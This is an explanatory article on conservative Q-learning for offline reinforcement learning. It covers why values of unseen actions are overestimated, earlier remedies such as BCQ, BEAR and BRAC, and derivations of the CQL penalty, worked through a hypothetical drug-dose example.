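# Conservative Q-learning: how it lowers the value of actions missing from the data, and why it does not enforce cost limits

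## Learning from a fixed dataset, and why unseen actions look too good

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) is a method for learning a decision-making rule from a fixed dataset of past decisions and their results. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues proposed it in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards, usually by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns only from the dataset and cannot test decisions of its own.

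Learning from a fixed dataset is most clearly appealing where experiments are expensive or hurt people. As Bista (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning*, a robot cannot safely crash thousands of times to learn. Operators also may not overload a working communications network just to find a better way to route traffic. Such systems do leave logs, but an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trained on them often fails by giving very high value estimates to actions that rarely or never appear in the logs.

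### States, actions and values

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) lists medicine among its motivating cases, because researchers could not try out a half-trained program on patients, but hospitals already have records of past treatment. Suppose each patient's record covers three days. The state, $s$, is what the patient's chart shows on a given day. The action, $a$, is the dose of a drug. The reward, $r$, is a number that scores the result. In this example, it is zero on the first two days and a recovery score on the third. A separate limit on side effects would need a second signal, called a cost. One line of the record, called a transition, consists of a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state, $s'$. The standard formal model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

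A policy, $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy that produced the data is called the behaviour policy, $\beta$. In a hospital, it would be a mixture of many doctors' habits. *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019) allows for this by defining $\beta$ as the distribution of actions in the dataset for each state, however many people contributed to it.

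Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so a reward two steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^2$. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is that expected sum after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. If we knew the Q-values of the best policy, we could act optimally by choosing the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

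Q-values obey a consistency condition, the Bellman equation: the value of acting today equals today's reward plus the discounted value of where the action leads. Q-learning turns this condition into a training procedure. For each recorded transition the algorithm computes a Bellman target,

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

and moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards $y$. The target itself contains an estimate, so the procedure corrects one estimate with the help of another, which the literature calls bootstrapping. In problems of any size a neural network, the critic, supplies the estimates. Actor-critic algorithms add a second network, the actor, which represents the policy and learns to pick actions with high Q-values. The actor's choice then stands in for the maximum in the formula.

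### How one overrated action spreads

In the target, $r$ and $s'$ come from the chart, but the algorithm picks $a'$ by choosing the action with the highest estimate. The critic trains only on the actions $a$ that doctors took. So the targets can depend on the critic's output for an out-of-dataset action, meaning one that appears rarely or never in the dataset for a given state (papers usually say "out-of-distribution", or OOD).

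If the Q-values are stored in a table, the entry for a missing action keeps its initial value, and the maximum may select that entry if the value happens to be high, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains. A neural network instead extrapolates from the actions in the dataset, which is less arbitrary but still doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate.

Suppose on day three the doctors gave either one unit of the drug, with an average recovery score of 6, or two units, with an average of 10. Nobody gave four units, which would have been toxic and scored −20. A critic that extends a straight line through the two known scores estimates 18 for four units. Everyone got two units on the first two days, and the critic gives no other dose a higher value then. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9.

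The target for day two is then 0.9 × 18 = 16.2, but with the best real option on day three it would be 0.9 × 10 = 9. The next backup (computing a target from the following state's value) carries the error to day one, where the target is 0.9 × 16.2 = 14.58 instead of 8.1.

| State and action | In the records? | Correct value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day three, four units | No | −20 | 18 |
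| Day two, two units | Yes | 9 | 16.2 |
| Day one, two units | Yes | 8.1 | 14.58 |

Two of the three wrong estimates are for actions in the records. The training error is zero because each recorded action's estimate exactly matches its target, so training gives no sign of the mistake. The resulting policy gives two units, two units and then four. Its estimated value on day one is 14.58, but its real value is 0.81 × (−20) = −16.2.

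The critic could just as easily have underestimated the value of four units. If it had put that value at 3, the maximum would have passed over that action and the targets would have been correct. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) call this kind of mistake extrapolation error and note that it can go in either direction, but that maximising over noisy estimates produces a persistent upward bias. With many unseen actions in every state, some estimate is likely to be too high, and the maximum selects it. An actor worsens the bias, because overestimates train it to choose the bad actions more often, which puts those actions into more targets. *SMAC* (2026), a paper on moving from offline to online training, describes this loop.

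Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, write the accumulation as an inequality. Let $\zeta_k(s,a)$ be the distance between the estimate and the optimal Q-value after $k$ rounds of training, and let $\delta_k(s,a)$ be the new error made in fitting round $k$'s target. Then

$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\right].$$

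Each backup shrinks old errors by the factor $\gamma$ and adds new ones. If the new errors never exceeded some fixed size, the total could not exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$ times that size, which is ten times for $\gamma = 0.9$ and a hundred times for $\gamma = 0.99$. But training never directly reduces the error at actions missing from the dataset, so there is no reason to expect a small bound on it.

A program learning online would largely correct this error. If it overrated four units, it would try four units, observe the harm and lower its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimates can even help an online learner, since they lead it to collect data where it has the least. A program learning from a fixed dataset can't try four units to check its estimate, so it can't correct the error this way.

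They triggered this failure easily when they trained DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm, to control a simulated one-legged robot. In one experiment, two agents ran the same algorithm and learned from the same stream of data, but only one of them acted in the simulator. The agent that did not act performed much worse in every trial, so poor data cannot explain the difference. In another experiment, the agent learned from a million transitions recorded from an expert controller. It soon chose actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

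Kumar, Tucker and colleagues found the same pattern with soft actor-critic (SAC), another standard algorithm, on expert data for a simulated running robot. The policy's real returns were negative while its Q-values were enormous. Larger datasets did not fix the problem, so ordinary overfitting does not explain it well. Kumar and Singh (2021) later described this kind of failure in *Offline reinforcement learning* and put the estimates at around $10^{10}$ in some cases.

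The dose example does not fully explain a figure that large. With $\gamma = 0.99$, no discounted sum of rewards can exceed a hundred times the largest single reward, and a single bad extrapolation shrinks at each backup, so it will not reach ten billion. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, explain the growth by a process they call self-excitation. A neural network uses the same weights for all its estimates, so raising the estimate for two units on day two also moves the estimate for four units on day three. If the second estimate rises by more than $1/\gamma$ times as much as the first, the target moves away faster than the first estimate approaches it, and both grow without limit.

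For a whole dataset, Yue and colleagues express this condition using a matrix that records how strongly the estimates move together. The values diverge if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is positive. In one run, they used steps 450 to 500 to correctly predict that the network would break down at step 605. They also observed that the highest-valued actions always moved to the edge of the permitted range, much as the highest dose comes out best in the example. Their analysis leaves out some stabilising devices that practical algorithms use, such as slowly updated copies of the critic for computing targets. Still, it changes the diagnosis somewhat, because querying unseen actions only makes divergence possible, and the way the network generalises determines whether it happens. They recommend layer normalisation, a standard rescaling inside the network, which prevented divergence in their tests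 even with 1% of the data. It seems less likely to correct a modest overestimate like the 18 above, which does harm without divergence.

The failure also depends on the data. If the behaviour policy chose uniformly at random among all actions, none would be missing from the dataset, and Levine and colleagues note that standard actor-critic algorithms can then do very well without any remedy.

### Action shift in training, state shift in use

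The learned policy's actions differ from the recorded ones, and this difference, called action shift, corrupts the targets during training. States do not yet cause the same problem, because every $s'$ in a target comes from the records, so training never evaluates the critic at an unrecorded state.

State shift occurs when the policy is used. A patient who has received an unusual dose may develop a condition that appears in no chart, so the policy must act in a state it never trained on. This can happen even to methods that don't use Q-values. Levine and colleagues consider a policy that imitates perfect decisions and errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the kind of states in its training data. Over $H$ steps, the best available bound on the expected number of mistakes grows like $H^2\epsilon$, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where the policy makes more. If the learner could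 visit those states and receive correct decisions there, the bound would grow only like $H\epsilon$. Ignoring constants, for a hundred steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bounds are 10 and 0.1 mistakes.

CQL and the methods before it mainly address action shift. Keeping a policy close to $\beta$ also limits how far the states can drift, but Levine and colleagues call the resulting bound very loose.

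### Remedies before CQL

Some remedies restrict the policy and leave the critic mostly unchanged. In batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), Fujimoto and colleagues train a generative model to propose actions similar to those in the dataset for a given state, allow small adjustments to the proposals, and select the one with the highest critic value. Four units would rarely be a candidate.

BEAR, the method from the 2019 paper by Kumar and colleagues, loosens this requirement. It aims to keep the policy to actions that $\beta$ takes reasonably often, but lets it distribute probability among them freely. This freedom helps when the recorded behaviour is poor. If doctors had picked doses at random, a policy forced to resemble their distribution would have to pick at random too, even though their data would be ideal for finding the best dose.

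Wu and colleagues then built a general framework, behaviour regularised actor-critic (BRAC), which penalises the policy for diverging from $\beta$. The penalty can be applied to both the target values and the policy's objective, or to the policy's objective alone. They found that simple variants performed well and that several earlier refinements were unnecessary. They also found that BEAR, at its recommended setting, almost never satisfied its closeness constraint, so in practice the constraint acted as a heavy penalty.

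Most of these methods need a fitted model of $\beta$, which is hard to get when the data mix several habits. If half the doctors give one unit and half give five, a single bell curve fitted to their choices peaks at three, a dose that nobody gave. *BRAC+* (2021) also proves that, under mild assumptions, Q-values can diverge with behaviour-regularised updates, so restricting the policy does not guarantee stable values.

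The other family of methods subtracts an estimate of uncertainty from each Q-value, so an action needs both a high Q-value and good support in the data to be chosen as the maximum. A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several critics and measure how much they disagree. But if every critic in the dose example continued the same straight line, they would all predict 18, so almost nothing would be subtracted and the error would remain. Levine and colleagues observe that uncertainty estimates good enough to guide exploration can still be too poor for offline use, where they have to show how reliable each Q-value is. In 2020 they judged that purely uncertainty-based methods performed worse in practice than policy constraints and conservative value estimates.

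*Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) still introduces the field as a choice between restricting the actor and modifying the critic. CQL, from Kumar and colleagues, modifies the critic by adding a penalty to the Q-function's training that lowers the values of actions the data do not support. This needs neither a fitted model of $\beta$ nor an explicit measure of uncertainty. Kumar and Singh argue that there is also no need to forbid an unseen action whose learned value is already low. In the example, once the estimate for four units falls below 10, two units again has the highest value on day three, and the target for day two becomes 9, which is correct. It is hard to lower the 18 that far without also lowering the 10, because one network produces both estimates.

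## The penalty, and how it moves value towards actions in the data

CQL's penalty increases the training loss when an estimate is high, like the 18 for four units. Kumar and colleagues start with a term that lowers the Q-values of certain actions, then add one that raises the Q-values of the actions in the dataset.

### Building the objective

The first step needs a proposal distribution, $\mu(a \mid s)$. It gives the probability of each action in a state, and so determines which Q-values the penalty lowers and how strongly. The new critic is the function $Q$ that minimises

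$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\mu}\left[Q(s,a)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim D}\left[\left(Q(s,a)-y\right)^2\right], \tag{1}$$

where $D$ is the dataset. The second term is ordinary Q-learning, the squared distance between each estimate and its Bellman target $y$, averaged over the recorded transitions. The previous round's critic supplies the targets, so they count as fixed numbers. The first term is the average Q-value of actions sampled from $\mu$, multiplied by the penalty weight $\alpha$. A high estimate for an action that $\mu$ favours now adds to the loss, whether or not the dataset contains the action.

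The states in the first term still come from the dataset, because training never evaluates the critic at unseen states.

An obvious choice for $\mu$ is the current policy $\pi$, because the policy's actions are the ones that enter the targets. Levine and colleagues also describe an adversarial choice, where $\mu$ makes the penalty as large as possible and therefore lands on the highest Q-values. In the dose example it would land on four units. (The version that Kumar and colleagues mainly tested softens this choice with a log-sum-exp.)

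Equation 1 does prevent overestimation if $\alpha$ is large enough, but Levine and colleagues judge it too conservative, since it tends to produce values far below the true ones. It lowers every action that $\mu$ includes, even one that the doctors chose all the time. The second step therefore subtracts the average Q-value of the recorded actions:

$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\mu}\left[Q(s,a)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\beta}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim D}\left[\left(Q(s,a)-y\right)^2\right]. \tag{2}$$

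The subtraction makes the penalty smaller when actions in the data have high values. It also takes little compute, because the actions in the records are already samples from $\beta$.

### The correction to a single action

The effect is easiest to see in a table, where each Q-value is a separate number and changing one leaves the others alone. For one state and one action, the part of Equation 2 that involves $Q(s,a)$ is

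$$\alpha\left(\mu-\beta\right)Q + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\beta\left(Q-y\right)^2,$$

with $\mu$ and $\beta$ now standing for the two probabilities of that action. The squared error carries the factor $\beta$ because that is how often the data contain the action in this state. If the records contain it several times, $y$ is the average of the targets. Setting the derivative with respect to $Q$ to zero gives $\alpha(\mu-\beta)+\beta(Q-y)=0$, and therefore

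$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = y - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right).$$

An action's value ends up below its Bellman target if the action's probability is higher under $\mu$ than in the dataset, above the target if it is lower, and equal to the target if the two probabilities are the same.

The correction can raise an action's value by at most $\alpha$, when $\mu$ gives the action zero probability, but it can lower the value without limit. If $\mu$ gives an action probability 0.5, the correction lowers its value by $4\alpha$ when the action makes up 10% of the records and by $49\alpha$ when it makes up 1%.

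The formula uses how frequently each action appears in a state's records, not the number of records. An action that makes up a tenth of them gets the same correction whether the state appears ten times or ten thousand times, so the correction does not measure statistical uncertainty. Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets*, point out that the weight $\alpha$ is also the same in every state, which they regard as a weakness when the policy should stay close to the data in some states but not in others.

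By the same calculation, Equation 1 gives $y-\alpha\mu/\beta$. In a table, the second step therefore adds exactly $\alpha$ to the value of every recorded action and does not change their order within a state. Without it, each step of the task would lower the value by an extra $\alpha$, and the backups would add up these reductions, reaching $100\alpha$ in an endless task with $\gamma = 0.99$. If some actions end the task sooner than others, the reductions could also change the order, because they would favour the actions that end it sooner.

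The effect of a given $\alpha$ depends on how the loss is written. *A Connection between One-Step RL and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues, 2023) leaves out the factor of ½ on the squared error, so a weight of 2 there has the same effect as $\alpha = 1$ here.

### A worked example with three doses

In one example state, doctors gave a low dose 60% of the time, a middle dose 30% and a high dose 10%. The current policy prefers the high dose, and $\mu$ equals the policy. The high dose has a true value of 3, but its target is 8 because the critic overrates an action in the next state. The other two targets are correct, and $\alpha$ is 1.

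| Dose | $\beta$ | $\mu = \pi$ | True value | Target | After Equation 1 | After Equation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.6 | 0.2 | 5 | 5 | 4.67 | 5.67 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| High | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 4 |

The policy gives the high dose five times as often as the doctors did, so Equation 2 lowers its value by 4. It gives the low dose a third as often as they did, so its value rises by two thirds. The high dose was ahead by 3 before the correction, but the low dose is now ahead, which is correct.

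Some individual values are still too high, though. The high dose has a value of 4 when its true value is 3, and the low dose has risen from a correct 5 to 5.67. Kumar and colleagues accept such errors because they only want the average over the policy's own choices to be a lower bound on the policy's true value. The correction lowers that average from $0.2\times5+0.3\times4+0.5\times8=6.2$ to 4.33, which is still above the true value of 3.7. A lower bound in this state needs $\alpha$ above about 1.34.

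Equation 1 already gives 3.33 at $\alpha = 1$, which is below 3.7, but this is partly because it undervalues the low and middle doses, whose targets were correct.

The correction applies whether or not a target is wrong. If the high dose really were worth 8, Equation 2 would still lower it to 4, and the policy would move away from the best treatment. The method assumes that, among rare actions, large overestimates are more common than truly high values. This assumption is reasonable in offline training, though not guaranteed, because the maximum selects overestimates and the data cannot correct them.

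### What happens to the averages

For the doctors' own mixture of doses, the correction averages out to nothing:

$$\sum_a \beta\,\alpha\left(\frac{\mu}{\beta}-1\right)=\alpha\left(\sum_a\mu-\sum_a\beta\right)=0,$$

since both sets of probabilities sum to one. In the example, the doctors' average is 5.0 under the targets and 5.0 after Equation 2. The penalty moves value from some actions to others, and a policy that copied the data would see no change.

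The average under $\mu$ falls by

$$\alpha\sum_a\mu\left(\frac{\mu}{\beta}-1\right)=\alpha\sum_a\frac{(\mu-\beta)^2}{\beta}.$$

The right side follows from the left by subtracting the average under $\beta$, which is zero, and collecting the terms. Every term on the right is a square divided by a positive number, so the sum cannot be negative, and it is zero only if $\mu$ and $\beta$ assign the same probability to every action. In the example, the low dose contributes 0.27, the middle dose 0 and the high dose 1.60. The total of 1.87 equals the drop from 6.2 to 4.33.

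Kumar and colleagues call this sum $D_{\text{CQL}}$ when $\mu$ is the policy. *Extreme Q-Learning* (2023) identifies it as the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Kumar and colleagues had not noticed this. So although CQL changes only the critic, it penalises the policy for its distance from the data, much as the older behaviour-regularised methods do directly.

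The choice of divergence matters most for rare actions. Suppose the doctors had given the high dose 1% of the time and the low dose 69%. The chi-squared divergence would rise about thirteenfold, from 1.87 to 24.4. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $\beta$ to the policy, which averages the logarithm of $\mu/\beta$ instead of the ratio, would rise only from 0.58 to 1.71. *Extreme Q-Learning* proposes a method based on KL and argues that it copes better with random actions in the dataset than CQL does. This argument is based on the general shape of the two divergences, so it does not show which method works better on a given dataset.

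The second step raises the values of the recorded actions in particular because raising all actions equally, though simpler, can increase a policy's estimated value. Kumar and colleagues consider raising the values of actions drawn from an arbitrary distribution $\nu$, and show that only $\nu = \beta$ guarantees that the penalty never raises the average for any policy. For any other $\nu$, the policy halfway between $\nu$ and $\beta$ is a counterexample, because its average rises by a quarter of $\alpha$ times the chi-squared divergence between $\nu$ and $\beta$. With a uniform $\nu$ over the three doses, that policy gives the low dose 47% of the time, the middle dose 32% and the high dose 22% (rounded). At $\alpha = 1$, the penalty would raise its estimated value to 0.17 above the average of its targets.

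### When the policy moves too

So far the policy has stayed fixed, but in training the actor changes in response to the corrected values. If $\mu$ follows the policy, the penalty changes too. Eysenbach and colleagues compare this to a competitive game in which the actor chooses actions with high values and the critic lowers the values of those actions. They note that this circular dependence can make learning unstable.

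In the three-dose example, the low dose has the highest value after the correction, so suppose the actor shifts to giving the low, middle and high doses with probabilities 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. The target for the high dose is still 8, but the policy now gives that dose less often than the doctors did, so Equation 2 raises its value to 8.5, which is again the highest. An actor that adjusts fully to each round of values could swing back and forth indefinitely.

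The swinging stops only if no dose has a higher corrected value than the doses the policy uses. At $\alpha = 1$ this happens when the policy gives the low dose 60% of the time and the high dose 40%. All three corrected values are then 5. The true value of this policy is 4.2, slightly worse than the doctors' 4.5. At $\alpha = 4$ the corresponding shares are 60%, 22.5% and 17.5%, much closer to the records. The penalty still allows the rare dose but makes it less attractive the more often the policy uses it. A larger $\alpha$ strengthens this effect.

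This calculation holds the faulty target at 8, so it understates the penalty's effect. In a full run, the penalty also acts in the next state, where the overestimate began. Eysenbach and colleagues explain that the backups then pass the lower value on to the states that lead there.

### Gap expansion

The two averages also give the result that Kumar and colleagues call gap expansion. Define the gap as the average Q-value under $\beta$ minus the average under $\mu$. The penalty leaves the first average alone and lowers the second by $\alpha D$, where $D$ is the chi-squared divergence between $\mu$ and $\beta$. So

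$$\mathbb{E}_\beta[Q_{\text{new}}]-\mathbb{E}_\mu[Q_{\text{new}}]=\mathbb{E}_\beta[y]-\mathbb{E}_\mu[y]+\alpha D.$$

Each update therefore raises the value of recorded actions, relative to the policy's actions, compared with an update without the penalty. In the example, the gap between the two starts at $5.0-6.2=-1.2$, so the critic assigns a higher value to the policy's choices than to the doctors'. After the correction, the gap is $+0.67$.

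The theorem in the paper, Theorem 3.4, makes a stronger claim. It compares the learned gap with the gap under the correct Q-values and says that the learned one is larger if $\alpha$ is large enough. Write $e(a)$ for the error in each target, the estimated target minus the correct one. The learned gap exceeds the correct gap when

$$\alpha > \frac{\sum_a(\mu-\beta)\,e(a)}{D}.$$

The numerator is positive if the overestimates are mostly at actions that $\mu$ favours. In the example the numerator is $0.4\times5=2$, so $\alpha$ must exceed about 1.07. At $\alpha=1$ the learned gap of 0.67 is smaller than the correct gap of 0.8.

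The published proof contains a sign error at this point. It subtracts $\alpha D$ from the gap, but the preceding lines imply that the term should be added. The threshold it then gives for $\alpha$ also has the wrong sign. For the three doses, the printed threshold would allow any positive $\alpha$, which the gap at $\alpha=1$ contradicts. The theorem still holds because the corrected threshold is finite whenever $\mu$ differs from $\beta$.

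Kumar and colleagues also looked for gap expansion in neural networks, using two datasets from a simulated one-legged robot, one from an expert controller and one more varied. At regular points in training, they sampled random actions, took the highest Q-value among them and subtracted the Q-value of the recorded action. A positive result means some random action looks better than the recorded one.

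The result was generally negative for CQL but positive on both datasets for BEAR, the earlier method that restricts the policy. On the expert data, BEAR's result kept rising, and the robot's performance eventually got worse. This fits BEAR's design, which keeps bad actions out of the targets but, unlike CQL, does not lower their Q-values. Those values can therefore stay too high and push the policy towards bad actions, against the constraint. The measurement supports the theorem but does not test it exactly, because it uses the best of several random actions, while the theorem uses an average under $\mu$.

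### Actions with no data at all

The correction divides by $\beta$, so it is undefined for an action that never appears in the data. When the values are stored in a table, setting $\beta=0$ for a dose removes the squared error from the objective and leaves only $\alpha\mu Q$, which has no minimum because it keeps falling as $Q$ falls. Suppose $\mu$ gives the dose a probability of 0.2, $\alpha$ is 1 and each training step moves the value by 0.1 times the slope. The value then falls by 0.02 per step, so the total drop depends only on the length of training. It is 20 after 1,000 steps and 2,000 after 100,000.

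If $\mu$ follows the current Q-values, the push weakens as the dose's value drops, so the value falls more slowly, but in a table it still falls without limit. If $\mu$ never proposes the dose, its value stays where it started. Kumar and colleagues avoid the problem in their derivation by assuming that every action has some probability in the data, which excludes the four-unit dose because it never appears there.

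In practice a network produces the estimates, and it cannot change one without affecting others. The earlier example fitted a straight line through the recovery scores for one and two units. If those two recorded doses are equally common and $\mu$ puts all its weight on four units, minimising Equation 2 over all straight lines gives estimates of $6+5\alpha$ for one unit, $10-5\alpha$ for two and $18-25\alpha$ for four.

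| $\alpha$ | One unit | Two units | Four units (never given) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10 | 18 |
| 0.3 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| True value | 6 | 10 | −20 |

The value for four units now has a definite minimum, because lowering it tilts the whole line and worsens the fit at the recorded doses. But no $\alpha$ makes two units the best choice, because on a straight line, if four units has a lower value than two, two must have a lower value than one. At $\alpha=0.5$ the policy picks one unit and scores 6, which is much better than −20 but less than the 10 that the records would support.

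A curve with one bend could rank the three doses correctly, but it could also pass through any three values, so the value of four units would again fall without limit, as in a table. A large network probably behaves more like the curve than the line, because it has enough weights to fit the recorded doses while lowering the value of the unrecorded one. How far that value falls depends on how much changing one dose's value in the network changes the others, and on when training stops.

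Kumar and colleagues describe this coupling with an approximation for small training steps in very wide networks. One step of size $\eta$ on the penalty changes the estimate for an action $a$ in state $s$ by about

$$-\eta\,\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\bar s\sim D}\sum_{\bar a}\left(\mu(\bar a\mid\bar s)-\beta(\bar a\mid\bar s)\right)K\left((\bar s,\bar a),(s,a)\right).$$

The number $K$ measures how much a change in the value at one state and action carries over to another. In a table, $K$ is zero for any two different entries. In a network, the value of an unrecorded action will fall if the action resembles those sampled from $\mu$, and rise if it resembles the recorded actions. For example, the value of a 1.9-unit dose would probably move with that of the recorded two-unit dose.

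*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) distinguishes unrecorded actions that lie between recorded ones, such as 1.5 units, from those that lie beyond them, such as four units. Actions beyond the recorded range have data on only one side to limit their estimated values, so errors can grow much larger. In the paper's experiments, recorded actions had an average size of about 0.6 to 0.8 of the maximum, but the actions with the highest learned values were almost always at the edge of the permitted range, as Yue and colleagues had also seen. Layer normalisation did not change this, because it may keep the values finite and still let them keep rising up to the edge of the range. The penalty therefore has to lower the values there, and it can do so reliably only if $\mu$ proposes actions that far out.

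## The log-sum-exp version and how it is trained

Kumar and colleagues derive the proposal distribution $\mu$ from the current Q-values, so the penalty falls most heavily on the actions with the highest estimates, even as those estimates change. A fixed distribution would have to be chosen in advance to cover the actions whose values the critic will overestimate most.

### Deriving the penalty

Take a single state and look for the $\mu$ with the highest average Q-value. With no other condition, the answer puts all the probability on one action, and it jumps whenever two actions change places. Kumar and colleagues smooth this out by adding the entropy of $\mu$, $\mathcal{H}(\mu)=-\sum_a\mu\log\mu$. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. It is zero if one action has all of it, and it is the logarithm of the number of actions if all are equally likely. The problem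 is then to maximise

$$\sum_a \mu(a)\,Q(s,a) + \mathcal{H}(\mu)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_a\mu(a)=1.$$

Setting the derivative for each action to zero gives $Q(s,a)-\log\mu(a)-1-\lambda=0$, where $\lambda$ is the multiplier that makes the probabilities sum to one. So $\log\mu(a)$ equals $Q(s,a)$ plus a constant that is the same for every action, and

$$\mu^*(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s,a')}.$$

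This is the softmax of the Q-values. Call the denominator $Z$. Since $\log\mu^*=Q-\log Z$, the entropy of $\mu^*$ is $\log Z$ minus its average Q-value. The two averages cancel in the sum, which leaves $\log Z$ as the maximum. Putting this into Equation 2 gives the version called CQL($\mathcal{H}$):

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\left[\log\sum_a\exp Q(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\beta}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim D}\left[\left(Q(s,a)-y\right)^2\right].\tag{3}$$

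The first term in the brackets is the log-sum-exp, a smooth version of the maximum. It lies between the highest Q-value and that value plus the logarithm of the number of actions. For the three doses with targets of 5, 4 and 8, it is 8.07.

In the paper's general formula, $\alpha$ multiplies the Q-values but not the entropy. Taken literally, that would make $\mu$ proportional to $\exp(\alpha Q)$. Equation 3, which the paper's algorithm uses, follows only if $\alpha$ multiplies the entropy as well.

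### What the gradient does to each action

The derivative of the new penalty with respect to one Q-value is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial Q(s,a)}\left(\log\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s,a')-\mathbb{E}_\beta[Q]\right)=\text{softmax}(Q)(a)-\beta(a\mid s).$$

A training step lowers an action's value if its softmax probability exceeds its share of the records, and raises the value if the share is larger. In the example, the softmax probabilities of the low, middle and high doses are 0.05, 0.02 and 0.94, and their shares of the records are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The derivatives, probability minus share, are therefore −0.55, −0.28 and +0.84. The high dose, which is overrated by 5, has the largest derivative in magnitude and is the only one whose value falls.

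The downward push on an action with no records is its softmax probability. In a table, its value therefore falls roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, rather than in proportion to the number of steps as it does with a fixed $\mu$. Once the action's value is well below the others, going from 1,000 to 100,000 steps lowers it by only about 4.6.

For recorded actions, setting the derivative of Equation 3 to zero gives the per-action correction of Equation 2 with the softmax in place of $\mu$:

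$$Q(s,a)=y-\alpha\left(\frac{\text{softmax}(Q)(a)}{\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right).$$

Now $Q$ appears on both sides, so the solution has to be numerical. For the three doses it comes out as follows.

| $\alpha$ | Low dose | Middle dose | High dose | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 3.07 |
| 1 | 5.28 | 4.40 | 5.15 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 4.59 | 4.19 | 0.92 |
| Without limit | 5.39 | 4.69 | 3.60 | 0.90 |
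| True value | 5 | 4 | 3 | |

At $\alpha=1$ the low dose is already ahead. At $\alpha=5$ all three doses are in the right order.

The high dose's value also falls much less than it would under a fixed $\mu$. If $\mu$ kept giving the dose a probability of 0.5, Equation 2 with $\alpha=5$ would lower its value from 8 to −12. Under Equation 3, the dose's softmax probability shrinks as its value falls, so the penalty pushes the value down less strongly. For given targets, Equation 3 has a single minimum if the Q-values are stored in a table and every action has some records, because the log-sum-exp is a convex function of the Q-values. An actor and a critic can therefore not swing between doses within one fit of the critic, as they can under Equation 2. They can still do so across fits, because the targets change as the policy does.

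### An imitation loss on the Q-values

The penalty can also be written as

$$\log Z-\sum_a\beta\,Q=-\sum_a\beta\left(Q-\log Z\right)=-\sum_a\beta(a\mid s)\log\text{softmax}(Q)(a).$$

The right-hand side is the cross-entropy of the recorded actions, which is the standard loss for training a classifier. A network trained on this loss alone would learn to imitate the doctors by predicting which dose they chose for each patient. CQL($\mathcal{H}$) applies this imitation loss to the Q-values, so the same set of values is trained both to predict the doctors' choices and to match the Bellman targets.

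As an imitation loss, the penalty depends only on differences between the Q-values of actions in the same state. Adding 100 to every Q-value in a state raises both the log-sum-exp and the average Q-value of the recorded actions by 100, so the penalty stays the same. The Bellman error therefore has to determine the overall level of the Q-values.

The cross-entropy equals the entropy of $\beta$ plus the KL divergence between $\beta$ and the softmax, and that divergence is zero only when the two distributions match. The lowest possible penalty in a state is therefore the entropy of the recorded actions, about 0.90 in the example. At that minimum, each Q-value is the logarithm of the action's share of the records plus a constant. The low dose is recorded six times as often as the high dose, so its Q-value is higher by $\log 6$, or 1.79, however large $\alpha$ becomes.

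The size of the rewards therefore matters. If all the scores were a hundred times larger, with targets of 500, 400 and 800, the correction with $\alpha=1$ could still lower the high dose's score by at most 9, because a softmax probability cannot exceed 1, and the ranking would not change. So an $\alpha$ that works well on one task can be far too weak on another with larger rewards.

### CQL(ρ)

In place of the entropy term that keeps $\mu$ spread out, the paper also considers subtracting the KL divergence between $\mu$ and a reference distribution $\rho$. The best $\mu$ is then proportional to $\rho\exp(Q)$, and the first term of the penalty becomes $\log\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\rho}[\exp Q(s,a)]$. (The paper's appendix prints the divergence with a plus sign, but only the minus sign in the main text leads to this solution.) A uniform $\rho$ gives CQL($\mathcal{H}$), apart from a constant. Kumar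 and colleagues call the general form CQL($\rho$), and in their tests $\rho$ is the policy from the previous round.

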